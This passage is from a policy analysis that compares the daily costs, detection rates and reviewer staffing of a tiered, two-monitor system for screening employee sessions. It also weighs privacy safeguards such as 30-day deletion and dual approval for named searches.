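The cost follows from the earlier assumptions. The filter forwards 90% of harmful sessions and, in the worst case, every harmless session that the costly monitor would wrongly flag. The second monitor costs ten times as much per session as the first and passes on 90% of true flags and 20% of false ones.

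| Per day | Specimen policy | Full reading by the costly monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of machine reading | about $80,000 | $405,000 |
| Harmful sessions that reach a reviewer | 8.7 | 9 |
| Transcripts people open | about 340 | 1,009 |
| Full-time reviewers | 7 | 21 |

The company saves about $325,000 a day and misses roughly one more harmful session every three days. Most of the drop in opened transcripts comes from the second monitor, which the company could also add to full reading. The random checks are a fairly weak safeguard, since they would find a wrongly dismissed flag only about once every three months.

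Under the policy, a machine reads everyone's words, including the bookkeeper's. Using tiers alone would leave 89% of sessions unread and cost about half as much, but it would let through nearly all the harm in the lower tier. A company with little to lose could reasonably choose tiers alone, and might have to under European law if it couldn't show that full reading was necessary.

Deleting the text after 30 days protects privacy but makes slow frauds harder to investigate, because only the event log will remain. The ban on performance reviews means the company will sometimes have to leave evidence of careless work unused.

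The two approvals for a named search will slow urgent investigations. The company could let a security officer search immediately and get the approvals within a day, as long as the auditor sees every such case. Without the approvals, a manager could find out what a particular clerk had written about him just by claiming to suspect fraud.
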